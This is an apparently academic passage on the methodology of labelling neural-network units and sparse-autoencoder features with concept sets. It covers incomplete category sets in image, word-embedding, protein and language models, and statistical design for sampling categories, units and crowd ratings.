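In another study of prostate tissue, *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for features that depend on the scanner. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on images of 8,141 tissue samples from two scanners, then trained a linear classifier to tell from the features which scanner an image came from. They counted features with large weights in this classifier as scanner-specific. No expert named any features. Witte and colleagues looked at top images themselves and left a review by pathologists to future work, so the study has no labels to test for transfer.

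The scanner-specific features often responded to similar or even identical tissue on both scanners, so a pathologist who saw their top images might well name them after a tissue structure. The images would not show that the strength of the response depended on the scanner. If researchers then set the activation threshold using images from one scanner, the feature could miss the same structure in images from the other.

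Witte and colleagues also tested whether removing scanner-specific features helps a classifier predict if the cancer will return within five years. They trained the classifier on images from one scanner and tested it on images from both, on samples from another part of the prostate, and on slices that were unusually thin, thick or heavily stained.

| Input to the classifier | Mean AUROC, the two scanners | Mean AUROC, the four other conditions |
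|---|---|---|
| Original image embedding | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All SAE features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| SAE features without the 256 most scanner-specific | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| SAE features without the 3,500 most scanner-specific | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Removing 3,500 features gave the best average under the new conditions, but improved on the original embedding by less than one percentage point. On thin slices, the original embedding was better, at 0.605 against 0.586. Features that distinguish two scanners therefore only partly indicate what will fail under other changes. For expert labelling, the classifier's weights could still offer a quick way to decide which labels to test first on a second scanner.

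### Labels after retraining

A label can also become outdated when developers train a network further for another task, as they often do. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two versions of AlexNet, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places. They retrained each for the other's task and used Network Dissection to label the 256 units of its last convolutional layer before and after.

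About half of the units kept their label, 139 of 256 when the object network was retrained on places and 135 of 256 when the place network was retrained on objects. The probe dataset was Broden each time, so the label changes came from the network. Some of them may be minor, because a unit that matches two concepts almost equally well can switch labels after a very small change. But retraining changed 46% and 47% of the labels, while the faint noise that Srivastava and colleagues added to images changed at most 18%, so such near-ties probably explain only part of the changes.

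A unit's new label often resembled its old one. Of the 117 units that changed when the object network was retrained to recognise places, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. Only 8 showed no clear similarity. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and during retraining its best matches were "white" and "crystalline". That unit might have been responding to something white and textured all along, in which case its first label was too narrow even before the retraining.

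These labels were automatic, and nobody has shown that expert labels would last as long. An expert's label of "white, textured surfaces" might have been right both before and after, while "white dog" would have failed. For a medical network, the practical solution is to run the probe dataset through it again after each round of training and compare every unit's top examples with the old ones. Experts then need to relabel only the units whose examples have changed. A random sample of the others is also worth checking, because a unit can keep its top examples and still respond differently to examples that activate it less strongly.

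## What an incomplete category set lets one conclude

Every category set leaves something out. SEMCAT has no grammatical categories, Broden has no words for position, and BI-RADS has no entry for the chest muscle that one mammogram unit responded to. Researchers still want to use such sets to determine how much of a network they can explain and which concepts it has units for. The same set can serve one purpose well and the other poorly.

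### Two shares that can move apart

The share of units labelled is a fraction of the units, and the share of concepts found is a fraction of the category set. Here are two invented layers, both compared with the same 20 concepts:

| Layer | Units that match a concept | Different concepts matched | Share of units labelled | Share of concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, 9 of which respond to dogs | 9 | 1 | 90% | 5% |
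| 1,000 units, 18 of which match a concept each | 18 | 18 | 1.8% | 90% |

Nearly every unit in the first layer has a label, but that label is always "dog". In the second layer, a researcher can find a unit for almost any concept on the list but can't explain the other 982 units. An auditor who wants to monitor a particular concept needs a high share of concepts found, while someone who wants to explain everything a layer does needs a high share of units labelled.

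Zhou and colleagues compare layers by their number of "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that a layer's units match, so nine units that all match "dog" count once. This number measures the variety of a layer's labels, but a wide layer has more chances to match each concept than a narrow one.

### Why a unit may have no match

A unit may go unlabelled for several reasons. The category set may lack the concept, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of Broden. The set may contain the concept only in a broader form, such as "leg" for a unit that responds to animal legs. The probe dataset may have too few examples for the score to reach the cut-off. Or the unit may respond to a mixture that nobody could name. The unit is uninterpretable only in the last case, and the score alone can't distinguish that case from the others.

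People managed to name 194 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Raters rejected Network Dissection's label for about 56 of these, so the program had failed to name a theme that people could recognise.

Researchers can estimate how often unmatched units respond to concepts missing from the category set by asking people to name a random sample of them. They should mix in some fake units made of random inputs as a control.

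### SEMCAT with fewer categories

Şenel and colleagues tested how the size of the category set affects their interpretability score. They drew random subsets of SEMCAT, ten of each size, and used them to score three sets of word vectors: their own embedding, made with the GloVe algorithm; random numbers; and a 110-dimensional space built from SEMCAT itself, with one dimension for each category. A word's value in the "cooking" dimension, for example, is its weighted score for cooking.

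These are the average scores out of 100, with all the words in each category and the more lenient setting, λ = 5:

| Categories in the set | GloVe | Random vectors | GloVe minus random | Space built from SEMCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 38.9 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 49.9 |
| 70 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 59.0 |
| 90 | 11.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 65.7 |
| 110 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 71.3 |

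All three scores rise as the set grows, but for different reasons.

Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so their score rises only because the best is taken from more scores. Each category can match at either end of the list, so a dimension has 60 chances of a lucky score with 30 categories and 220 with 110. Small categories probably produce many of the lucky scores, since a single word is worth 5 points in a category of 20 words. When Şenel and colleagues kept only 40% of the words in each category, the random vectors' score with 110 categories rose from 5.1 to 6.7.

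GloVe gains 3.6 points, 2.8 more than the random vectors. Some of that difference reflects real coverage. For example, GloVe's second dimension mainly separates words for sciences, so it can score well only if the set includes "sciences" or something similar. But part of the difference may be luck. Related words have similar GloVe vectors, so they tend to fall close together along any direction, sometimes all at one end. Random vectors have no such clusters. A fairer control would rotate the GloVe space at random, which mixes the dimensions but keeps the distances between words.

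The space built from SEMCAT gains the most because the same words define its dimensions and score them, so the 71.3 is not independent evidence that these dimensions are interpretable. The lower scores are more informative. Şenel and colleagues appear to have kept all 110 dimensions when they reduced the number of categories, so with 30 categories, 80 dimensions had lost their own category. If the other 30 still averaged 71.3, the 80 must have averaged about 27 to give an overall score of 38.9.

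Those 80 dimensions had not changed. The "cooking" dimension ranks cooking words just as well when "cooking" is missing from the category set, but it gets a much lower score. The score stays above the level of random vectors, presumably because SEMCAT's categories overlap and a related category can partly substitute for the missing one.

### Do more categories bring diminishing returns?

Şenel and colleagues conclude that adding categories brings diminishing returns and that SEMCAT already gives nearly optimal results. The first conclusion is correct, since GloVe's score rises by 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 points with each successive 20 categories.

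However, the average gain from drawing more categories must shrink with any fixed list, whether the list is nearly complete or covers a tiny part of what people could name, and it shrinks even for the random vectors. This is because a new category raises a dimension's score only if it beats the best category so far, which gets harder as the set grows.

The steps also shrink in relative terms, from a 67% increase in categories (30 to 50) to a 22% increase (90 to 110). GloVe gains about 1.9 points per doubling of the set in the first step and 2.1 in the last, so there is no sign of a plateau. If the trend continued, 220 categories would give a score of about 14. Şenel and colleagues themselves expect a complete set to give higher scores than SEMCAT does, which is hard to reconcile with "near optimal".

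Subsampling also can't show the effect of adding a kind of category that the full set lacks. For example, no subset of SEMCAT can show how many dimensions separate verbs from nouns.

Missing words within a category may matter more than missing categories. With 110 categories but only 40% of their words, GloVe scores 8.9 and the random vectors 6.7, a gap of 2.2 points. With 30 complete categories, the gap is 4.1. The comparison is imperfect because Şenel and colleagues kept the words closest to each category's centre, not a random 40%. Still, someone with limited time to extend a category set might complete the existing categories before adding new ones.

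### Protein models and Swiss-Prot

Proteins are useful for studying incomplete category sets because experts have already annotated so many of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Swiss-Prot's curators record features such as binding sites and domains, which are sections of a protein that usually fold independently. The curators labelled proteins, not model units, so a unit that matches a Swiss-Prot annotation has not itself been labelled by an expert.

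Simon and Zou compared the neurons of a small protein model, ESM-2 8M, with SAE features trained on the same layers. They counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5. The table gives the highest counts for a layer:

| | Units in a layer | Units that match | Share of units labelled | Concepts found, of 433 | Share of concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 14% | 15 | 3% |
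| SAE features | about 10,000 | 2,548 | about 25% | 143 | 33% |

The SAE has 55 times as many matching units as there are matching neurons, but it also has about 32 times as many units in total, so the share that match is less than twice as high. The tenfold increase in concepts found is better evidence that the SAE separates things that the neurons mix together.

Having more units also gives the SAE more chances of an accidental match. Simon and Zou therefore shuffled the protein model's weights and trained SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so chance does not explain the 2,548 matching features in the original model. But hundreds of the shuffled model's features were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid, which even a shuffled model can detect from its input. If the category set had included amino acid types, the shuffled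 model would have had hundreds of labelled units.

According to Simon and Zou, fewer than 20% of the features across layers have a Swiss-Prot label. The best layer's 25% is higher, so the two figures may use different criteria. Some of the unlabelled features are still interpretable. When Simon and Zou grouped features with similar directions, they found a cluster without any Swiss-Prot label and identified it as responding to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. But one cluster isn't enough to estimate how many of the other unlabelled features people could name.

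An incomplete set can also lead to misleading labels for units that do match a category. Three features were labelled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in one group of proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that group. The other two responded to beta barrels in general, so their labels are too narrow, even though all three features count as labelled.

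A feature can also go unmatched because of the scoring rule, even when the right concept is in the set. One feature responds to only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall counted by amino acid is 0.011, so its usual F1 score is about 0.02, too low for a match. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature responds anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1.

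### Half the concepts, an eighth of the features

A larger protein model yields many more of the concepts. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 476 Swiss-Prot concepts to compare ESM-2 8M with a version that has 3 billion parameters. Each SAE had 20,480 features. These are the results for one of their two SAE designs:

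| Kind of concept | Concepts | Found in the 3-billion model | Found in the 8-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 195 (76%) | 72 (28%) |
| Regions | 55 | 20 (36%) | 13 (24%) |
| Motifs | 37 | 5 (14%) | 3 (8%) |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 5 (100%) | 4 (80%) |
| Other features | 10 | 3 (30%) | 1 (10%) |
| All | 476 | 233 (49%) | 95 (20%) |

The six kinds contain only 378 of the 476 concepts, but they include every concept the SAEs found. The other 98 presumably belong to kinds for which neither SAE had a match. The overall figure of 49% therefore depends heavily on which concepts are in the set. Domains make up just over half of the concepts but 84% of those found, and a set with more motifs would have given a lower figure for the same SAE.

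The share of features labelled is much lower than the share of concepts captured. The larger model's SAE had 2,461 feature-concept matches. Even if each match involved a different feature, only 12% of the 20,480 features would have a label. A reader told that the SAE "captures half of known concepts" could easily assume that half of its features are understood.

A concept that has no match in one SAE may have one in another. For the small model, 95 concepts had a match with the first SAE design and 72 with the second, while Simon and Zou found matches for up to 143 of their 433 concepts in the same model. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the protein model lacks the concept.

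### When one share rises and the other falls

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, report a case where the two shares suggest opposite conclusions. They trained RumiFold, a general-purpose language model, to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins. It receives each protein as a list of vectors from a separate protein model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on those vectors and on RumiFold's internal values, before and after training it to predict protein functions.

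Researchers tried to label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts. A feature got a label only if it predicted the concept on new proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size did. They also counted how many of 389 concepts, covering domains, motifs, binding sites and active sites, had a dedicated feature.

| SAE | Features labelled | Concepts with their own feature, of 389 |
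|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 21.3% | 61 (16%) |
| RumiFold before function training | 13.6% | 95 (24%) |
| RumiFold after function training | 13.7% | 118 (30%) |
| Untrained | 1.1% | not reported |

The input vectors look the most interpretable when measured by the share of units labelled, but they rank last by the share of concepts found. Most of their labelled features detect whole families of proteins, and these features cover few of the 389 concepts. RumiFold's features are more useful for finding active sites, the parts of proteins that do the chemistry. After function training, 19 of the 69 active-site concepts have their own feature in RumiFold, compared with 7 in the input vectors.

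The untrained SAE shows how many labels to expect by chance. If chance matches were as frequent in the trained SAE, they would account for about one in twelve of its labels. Without this control, the 13.7% would be hard to interpret, because with 9,276 concepts to choose from, almost any unit is likely to match one.

Lu and colleagues call their label scores lower bounds because Swiss-Prot is incomplete. If a feature responds to a real binding site that nobody has recorded, the response counts as a false alarm. But gaps in the records can also inflate a feature's score. If curators have recorded 10 of 20 real sites, and a feature responds to 8 of those 10 but to none of the others, its measured recall is 80% but its true recall is 40%. The scores are lower bounds only if the features respond to unrecorded sites about as often as to recorded ones.

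The 13.7% figure probably underestimates the share of features people could name, because even 9,276 concepts leave out a great deal. It is not a strict lower bound, though, because some labels are accidental.

### Adding a kind of category that was missing

Researchers can add a new kind of concept to a category set instead of more concepts of the same kind. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) added the local shape of a protein. They described the surroundings of each amino acid with 44 numbers, most of them measures of how the chain bends, twists and touches other parts of itself. They then trained a classifier for each of 10,240 SAE features of ESM-2 8M to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active.

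They compared shape with annotations from InterPro, which combines several protein databases, with short sequence patterns, and with position in the chain. The table gives the share of features in layer 4 for which each did significantly better than chance:

| Type of annotation | Features with a significant match |
|---|---|
| InterPro, by amino acid | 61.5% |
| Sequence pattern | 77.6% |
| Position in the chain | 79.2% |
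| Local shape | 92.8% |
| Any type | 93.5% |

Shape is thus significantly related to at least 31% of the features that had no significant match in InterPro by amino acid. But significance is a low bar here, since position in the chain is also significantly related to 79% of features, and few people would consider a feature explained because it is slightly more common near one end of a protein.

But shape predicts the activity of most features only weakly. Setlur and colleagues measured the strength of the predictions by AUPRC on proteins they had not used for training. A feature is typically active on about 1% of the amino acids in a protein, so random guessing gives about 0.01. Of the features in layer 4 with a significant match to shape, 82% had an AUPRC below 0.3, and only 6% were above 0.6. So shape predicts activity at least moderately well for about 17% of all features in the layer,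 and very well for fewer than 6%. The fits were weaker in the other two layers they tested.

So at most 17% of the features both lack an InterPro match and are at least moderately predictable from shape. The true share is probably lower, since some of the features that shape predicts well also have an InterPro match. Setlur and colleagues give examples of features that only shape predicts accurately, so shape explains some of the features that InterPro leaves out, but probably not most of them.

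Shape descriptions can also separate features that share a label. Four features had the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each responded to a different part of the domain, and their shape descriptions differed too. The label was correct for all four but too broad to tell them apart.

A trained classifier can show that shape predicts a feature's activity, but it doesn't provide a written label for the feature. Most of the shapes came from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structure. AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learned from protein sequences, so they may share regularities that real structures lack. Setlur and colleagues checked a small number of cases against structures from experiments.

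### Concepts without a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Language models have no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, but people can list every member of many small categories. Templeton and colleagues used such lists to test how many concepts had a feature in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short text such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active at its end. The model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically named the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would not count as a match for Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count.

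Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many parts of the city, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE, which had 34 million features. The missing features therefore do not show that the model lacked knowledge of the other boroughs.

A borough may seem to lack a feature for several reasons. Its feature may have been only the sixth most active, or the feature's explanation may have been too vague. The SAE may also represent the borough by a combination of features rather than by a single dedicated one. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Or the SAE may have failed to learn the concept because it was too rare.

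Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended strongly on how often its name occurred in data similar to the SAE's training data. Elements named often almost always had a feature, while those named rarely usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was similar in all four categories.

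That frequency depended on the number of live features. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when it occurred slightly less than once in as many tokens as the SAE had live features:

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Live | Frequency needed for an even chance |
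|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | about once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. The rule is approximate because the counts come from searching for a concept's name, so the count for "lead" the metal includes "lead" the verb. The experiment also can't show whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training data or in Claude 3 Sonnet's, because the two were very similar.

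The share of concepts found depends on how common the chosen concepts are. A list of capital cities will give a higher share than a list of villages from the same SAE. To compare two categories fairly, researchers should match their concepts by frequency. Otherwise they may conclude that an SAE represents animals better than minerals when people simply write about animals more often.

Researchers need other evidence to claim that the model itself lacks a concept. They could ask the model about the concept, as Templeton and colleagues did with the boroughs, or train a classifier to detect it from all the activations in a layer. If both fail, the claim is more plausible, although the information could still be in another layer or in a form that the classifier can't detect.

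### How to word a claim

The safest change is to replace "interpretable units" with "units that match a concept in this set". A claim should also name the set, the cut-off and the control, since a different choice of any of them could have changed the number. These wordings fit the kinds of evidence above:

| Evidence | Wording that it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One unit passes the cut-off for a concept | "Of the concepts in this set, 'beta barrel' fits this unit best." | "This unit represents beta barrels." |
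| One unit matches nothing | "No concept in this set passed the cut-off for this unit." | "This unit is uninterpretable." |
| Share of units labelled, with a control | "Swiss-Prot concepts match 13.7% of the features, against 1.1% in an untrained SAE." | "We understand 13.7% of the model", or "86.3% of the features have no meaning." |
| Share of concepts found | "This SAE has a matching feature for 233 of 476 concepts." | "The model has learned half of known biology." |
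| Scores rise as the set grows | "The score rose by 3.6 points, against 0.8 for random vectors." | "Gains are shrinking, so the set is nearly complete." |
| A new kind of category passes a significance test | "Local shape predicts this feature's activity better than chance." | "Local shape explains this feature." |
| People name a sample of unmatched units | "People named 12 of 40 unmatched units and 2 of 40 fake ones." | "The set missed 30% of the interpretable units." |
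| No feature found for a concept the model can discuss | "We found no dedicated feature for this borough in this SAE." | "The model does not represent this borough." |

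## Working out how many categories and units to test

Suppose a team studying an image network draws 10 categories at random from a list of 1,000 semantic categories and has experts label 30 units in each, for 300 in all. In tests on new images, 240 of the labels (80%) hold. The usual formula for a percentage gives a 95% margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. That margin is too small for conclusions about the other 990 categories, because the formula treats the 300 labels as independent, while labels in the same category tend to hold or fail together and the team has sampled only 10 categories.

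### Tested categories are a sample

Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1960s. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates it with two titles for the same brain-imaging study. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but it needs evidence that a different set of nouns and verbs would have given the same result.

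The psychologist Herbert Clark made the problem widely known in a 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", although Edmund Coleman had raised it in 1964, according to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Statisticians call an effect fixed if the tested items are the only ones of interest, and random if they represent a larger population. Researchers treated their participants as random and their words as fixed, but still drew conclusions about language in general.

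Clark's remedy combined two test statistics. F₁ tests whether a result would hold for new participants, and F₂ whether it would hold for new words:

min F′ = F₁·F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ and F₂ are both 8, min F′ is only 4, so the combined test is harder to pass. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how often such tests produce false positives. In extreme cases, using F₁ or F₂ alone produced at least ten times as many as intended. But min F′ was very conservative when the words differed little, so it could miss real effects.

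Others replied that a good design can remove much of the problem. In *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) discuss matching or counterbalancing words to control the differences between them, which makes separate tests for participants and words unnecessary. The invented team could similarly compare two labelling methods by having both label the same units. A difficult category would then lower both scores, and its effect on the comparison would largely cancel out unless one method was especially bad at that category, as Network Dissection was with textures in AlexNet.

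Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends multilevel models over the separate tests, and logistic models for yes-or-no outcomes. For the invented study, such a model would be

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + aₖ

where p is the probability that a label in category k holds, b is the overall level and aₖ is the category's deviation from it. With category as a fixed effect, the team estimates ten separate deviations, which give no information about an eleventh category. With category as a random effect, the team assumes that the deviations come from one distribution and estimates its spread, which indicates how much a new category is likely to differ.

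In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2020) argues that the same error affects much of psychology, because researchers also want to generalise over tasks and research sites but rarely include these as random effects. In work on unit labels, the equivalents would be experts, scanners and probe datasets. Of the 38 commentaries published with the article, one denied that there was a crisis, and another objected that random effects would not solve the problem of generalisability. The second objection applies here whenever researchers pick their categories by hand. If the team had chosen ten categories with plenty of good photographs, the model would still estimate the spread, but only for categories of that sort.

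Treating categories as fixed is sometimes correct, as the blog post also points out. A hospital that uses a network to look for only ten findings can test all ten and has no others to generalise to.

### What 300 units are worth

The precision lost by testing units in groups depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between categories. It ranges from 0, where a unit's category doesn't help predict whether its label will hold, to 1, where the labels in a category either all hold or all fail. When 80% of labels hold overall and ρ is 0.1, the success rates of categories have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so some categories would normally be near 67% and others near 93%.

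Score each label 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and let σ² be the variance of these scores. The total for m units in one category has a variance of mσ² from the units themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because each pair of units tends to go the same way. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the category's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which would be 1 without any correlation. Dividing the number of units by the design effect gives the number of independent units that would carry the same information.

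With 30 units per category and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 units are worth about 77. Here are some alternatives:

| Design | Units | Design effect | Equivalent independent units | Margin of error around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories of 30 | 300 | 3.9 | 77 | 8.9 points |
| 60 categories of 5 | 300 | 1.4 | 214 | 5.4 points |
| 10 categories of 60 | 600 | 6.9 | 87 | 8.4 points |
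| 20 categories of 30 | 600 | 3.9 | 154 | 6.3 points |

Doubling the number of units in the same ten categories hardly helps. However many units the team labels there, they can never be worth more than 10/ρ = 100 independent ones. (The margins for ten categories should really be slightly larger, because ten categories give only a rough estimate of how much categories vary.)

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption. It can be checked roughly against the AlexNet evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, which gives the number of accepted labels for six kinds of category. An analysis of variance on those counts gives a ρ of about 0.08 for the automatic labels and close to 0 for the human ones. Six kinds are too few for a firm estimate, and the 0.08 depends mostly on the textures. The choice of ρ matters a great deal, because the 300 units in ten categories would be equivalent to 190 independent units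 if ρ were 0.02, but only 31 if it were 0.3. A pilot study with a few units in each of many categories would give a better estimate.

More categories also cost more. Suppose the team needs two hours to collect images for a new category and five minutes to label and test a unit. Ten categories of 30 then take 45 hours, while 60 categories of 5 take 145. If a category costs C and a unit costs c, the most efficient number of units per category is

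m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here C/c is 24, so m is √(24 × 9), or about 15. In roughly the same 45 hours, the team could test 14 categories with 15 units each. Those 210 units would be worth about 88 independent ones, slightly more than the original 300 were worth. The gain is modest because each new category takes a long time to add in this example. If the images already existed, smaller groups of units would be much better.

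### When every held-out category passes

The team also takes a single channel labelled "striped" and tests it on ten held-out categories drawn at random from the list. The label passes in all ten. It might still fail in many of the others. If a fraction f of all categories would fail, the chance of ten passes in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

So the team can rule out, at 95% confidence, only that more than 26% of categories would fail. The limit falls slowly as the number of categories grows:

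| Held-out categories tested, all passed | Share of categories that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

One failure among the ten would raise the limit from 26% to 39%. The limit is lower for a short list because the tested categories make up much of it. If the list had 20 categories and ten chosen at random passed, one could conclude with the same confidence that at most three of the 20 would fail.

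The calculation assumes that each pass is correct. But with only five striped images per category, a channel that misses 20% of striped images would still respond to all five about a third of the time. The team therefore needs enough images per category as well as enough categories. The 26% figure also applies only to the list of categories the team drew from. If that list contains no aerial photographs, the ten passes are not evidence of how the channel responds to them.

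### Why an interval for 60 units may not describe the layer

Random selection matters for units too. In DeepMiner, at least one expert named 45 of 60 units, or 75%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion p in a sample of n, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 63% to 84%. One could read this range as the share of units in the layer that experts could name.

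That conclusion would be wrong because the interval assumes a random sample, and Wu and colleagues picked the 60 units for their influence on the network's predictions. Influential units may be easier to name than the rest, for example because they respond to clear signs of cancer, or they may be harder. Without an assumption about the other 1,988 units, the results show only that the share for the whole layer lies between 45/2,048 (2%) and 2,033/2,048 (99%).

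The 75% figure is a complete count of the 60 influential units, so it has no sampling error as a description of those units. It could still depend on the choice of experts, since another radiologist and physicist might have named 38 units or 52. An interval based on the number of units cannot include that uncertainty, and estimating it would take more experts.

Extending the result to the layer would require a second, random sample. Suppose the experts looked at 60 random units from the remaining 1,988 and named 24, or 40%. The estimate for the layer would weight each group by its size:

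(60 × 0.75 + 1,988 × 0.40) / 2,048 = 0.41

The 95% interval would run from about 30% to 53%. The influential units hardly affect this estimate because they make up only 3% of the layer. Anyone who wants to explain the classifier's predictions may reasonably care more about the 75%.

### Which inputs to show raters

Once the team has chosen its categories and units, people have to judge whether each label's concept is present in particular images. They can't judge every image, but *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that looking only at a unit's strongest activations misses valuable information about how it behaves at other activation levels.

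Random samples can miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, therefore choose images by how much each is likely to affect the score. The paper is the final version of their crowdsourcing study, with a larger validation experiment and more cautious estimates of the savings than the earlier version.

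The score is the correlation between a unit's activation and a concept's presence. It equals the average of ā·c̄ over all images, where ā and c̄ are the activation and the concept's presence, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. A few images with large products account for much of the total, so the best sampling rule picks each image with probability proportional to |ā·c̄|.

The rule needs to know where the concept is present, which is what the raters are supposed to find out. Oikarinen and colleagues get around this with a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then mix the resulting probabilities with uniform sampling:

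q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of picking image x at random. When they calculate the correlation, they multiply each image's contribution by p(x)/q(x), so an image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection and caps the weights at 1/0.2 = 5.

This method reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The saving depended on how accurately SigLIP recognised the concept. With 180 images per unit, the average error was 9% of the true correlation when SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, against 68% for random images. When SigLIP did little better than chance, both errors were about 27%. A general-purpose model is therefore unlikely to save much effort for a team working with mammograms. Sampling by activation alone is a reasonable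 fallback, since it also did much better than random sampling in the simulations.

For a test on held-out categories, the team should also sample each category separately. Otherwise, most of the 180 images may come from the few categories that activate the unit strongly, leaving too few from the others to detect a miss.

### How to combine the votes

Crowd workers in the validation experiment were wrong about 23% of the time. A majority vote deals badly with errors at this rate when the concept is rare. *Beyond Top Activations* instead calculates the probability that the concept is present, given the votes and a starting estimate called the prior. If every rater errs independently at rate η, Bayes' rule simplifies to

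odds after voting = prior odds × [(1 − η)/η]^(yes votes − no votes)

With η = 0.23, each extra "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by about 3.3. If the prior is 5% and there are three raters, two "yes" votes and one "no" raise the probability to 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three "yes" votes raise it to 66%. The method uses these probabilities without rounding them to yes or no.

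This cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3 and, together with the sampling method, cut the total cost by a factor of about 40. The main study used 180 images and three raters for each of 1,000 unit-label pairs, at $2.16 per pair, or $2,160 in total. Random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. The typical error for a single label is still 20% to 25% of the true correlation, so the method is better for comparing averages over many labels than for ranking two labels of one unit.

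The prior can also come from SigLIP, which lowers the error further but makes the result less independent, because the best labelling method in the study had used SigLIP to choose its labels. On one of the two networks, that method's average correlation was 0.245 with the SigLIP prior, compared with 0.157 for CLIP-Dissect. With the same prior for every image, the figures were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the model that supplies the prior also helped to choose some of the labels, researchers should report results both with that prior and with the same prior for every image.

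The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Three radiologists who learned the same misleading rule would make the same mistake, and the formula would count their agreement as strong evidence.

Better raters can reduce the number of votes needed. When three of the researchers rated images for the validation units, their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the crowd workers. If experts erred 5% of the time, two "yes" votes would raise a 5% prior to 95%.

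Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers' lack of domain knowledge may favour simple descriptions over complex ones. A crowd worker can reliably check for "white dots" but will make many mistakes when checking for "pleomorphic calcifications". Those mistakes lower the measured correlation, so the medical label could score lower than the simple one even if it describes the unit better.

Expert raters would reduce this bias, but checking all 300 labels in the invented study would take a long time. If two experts each judged 180 images per label, they would make 108,000 judgements, which would take 150 hours at five seconds each. The team could instead check five random labels in each of the ten categories, which would take 25 hours. With ρ = 0.1, those 50 labels would be worth about 36 independent ones, nearly half as many as all 300 would be worth.

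### What a study should state

| Item | Example from the invented study |
|---|---|
| Categories covered by the claim, and how the team chose those it tested | 10 drawn at random from a list of 1,000 |
| How the team chose the units | 30 at random from those that respond to each category |
| Results for each category, and ρ | Labels that held out of 30, for all ten categories; ρ = 0.1 (assumed) |
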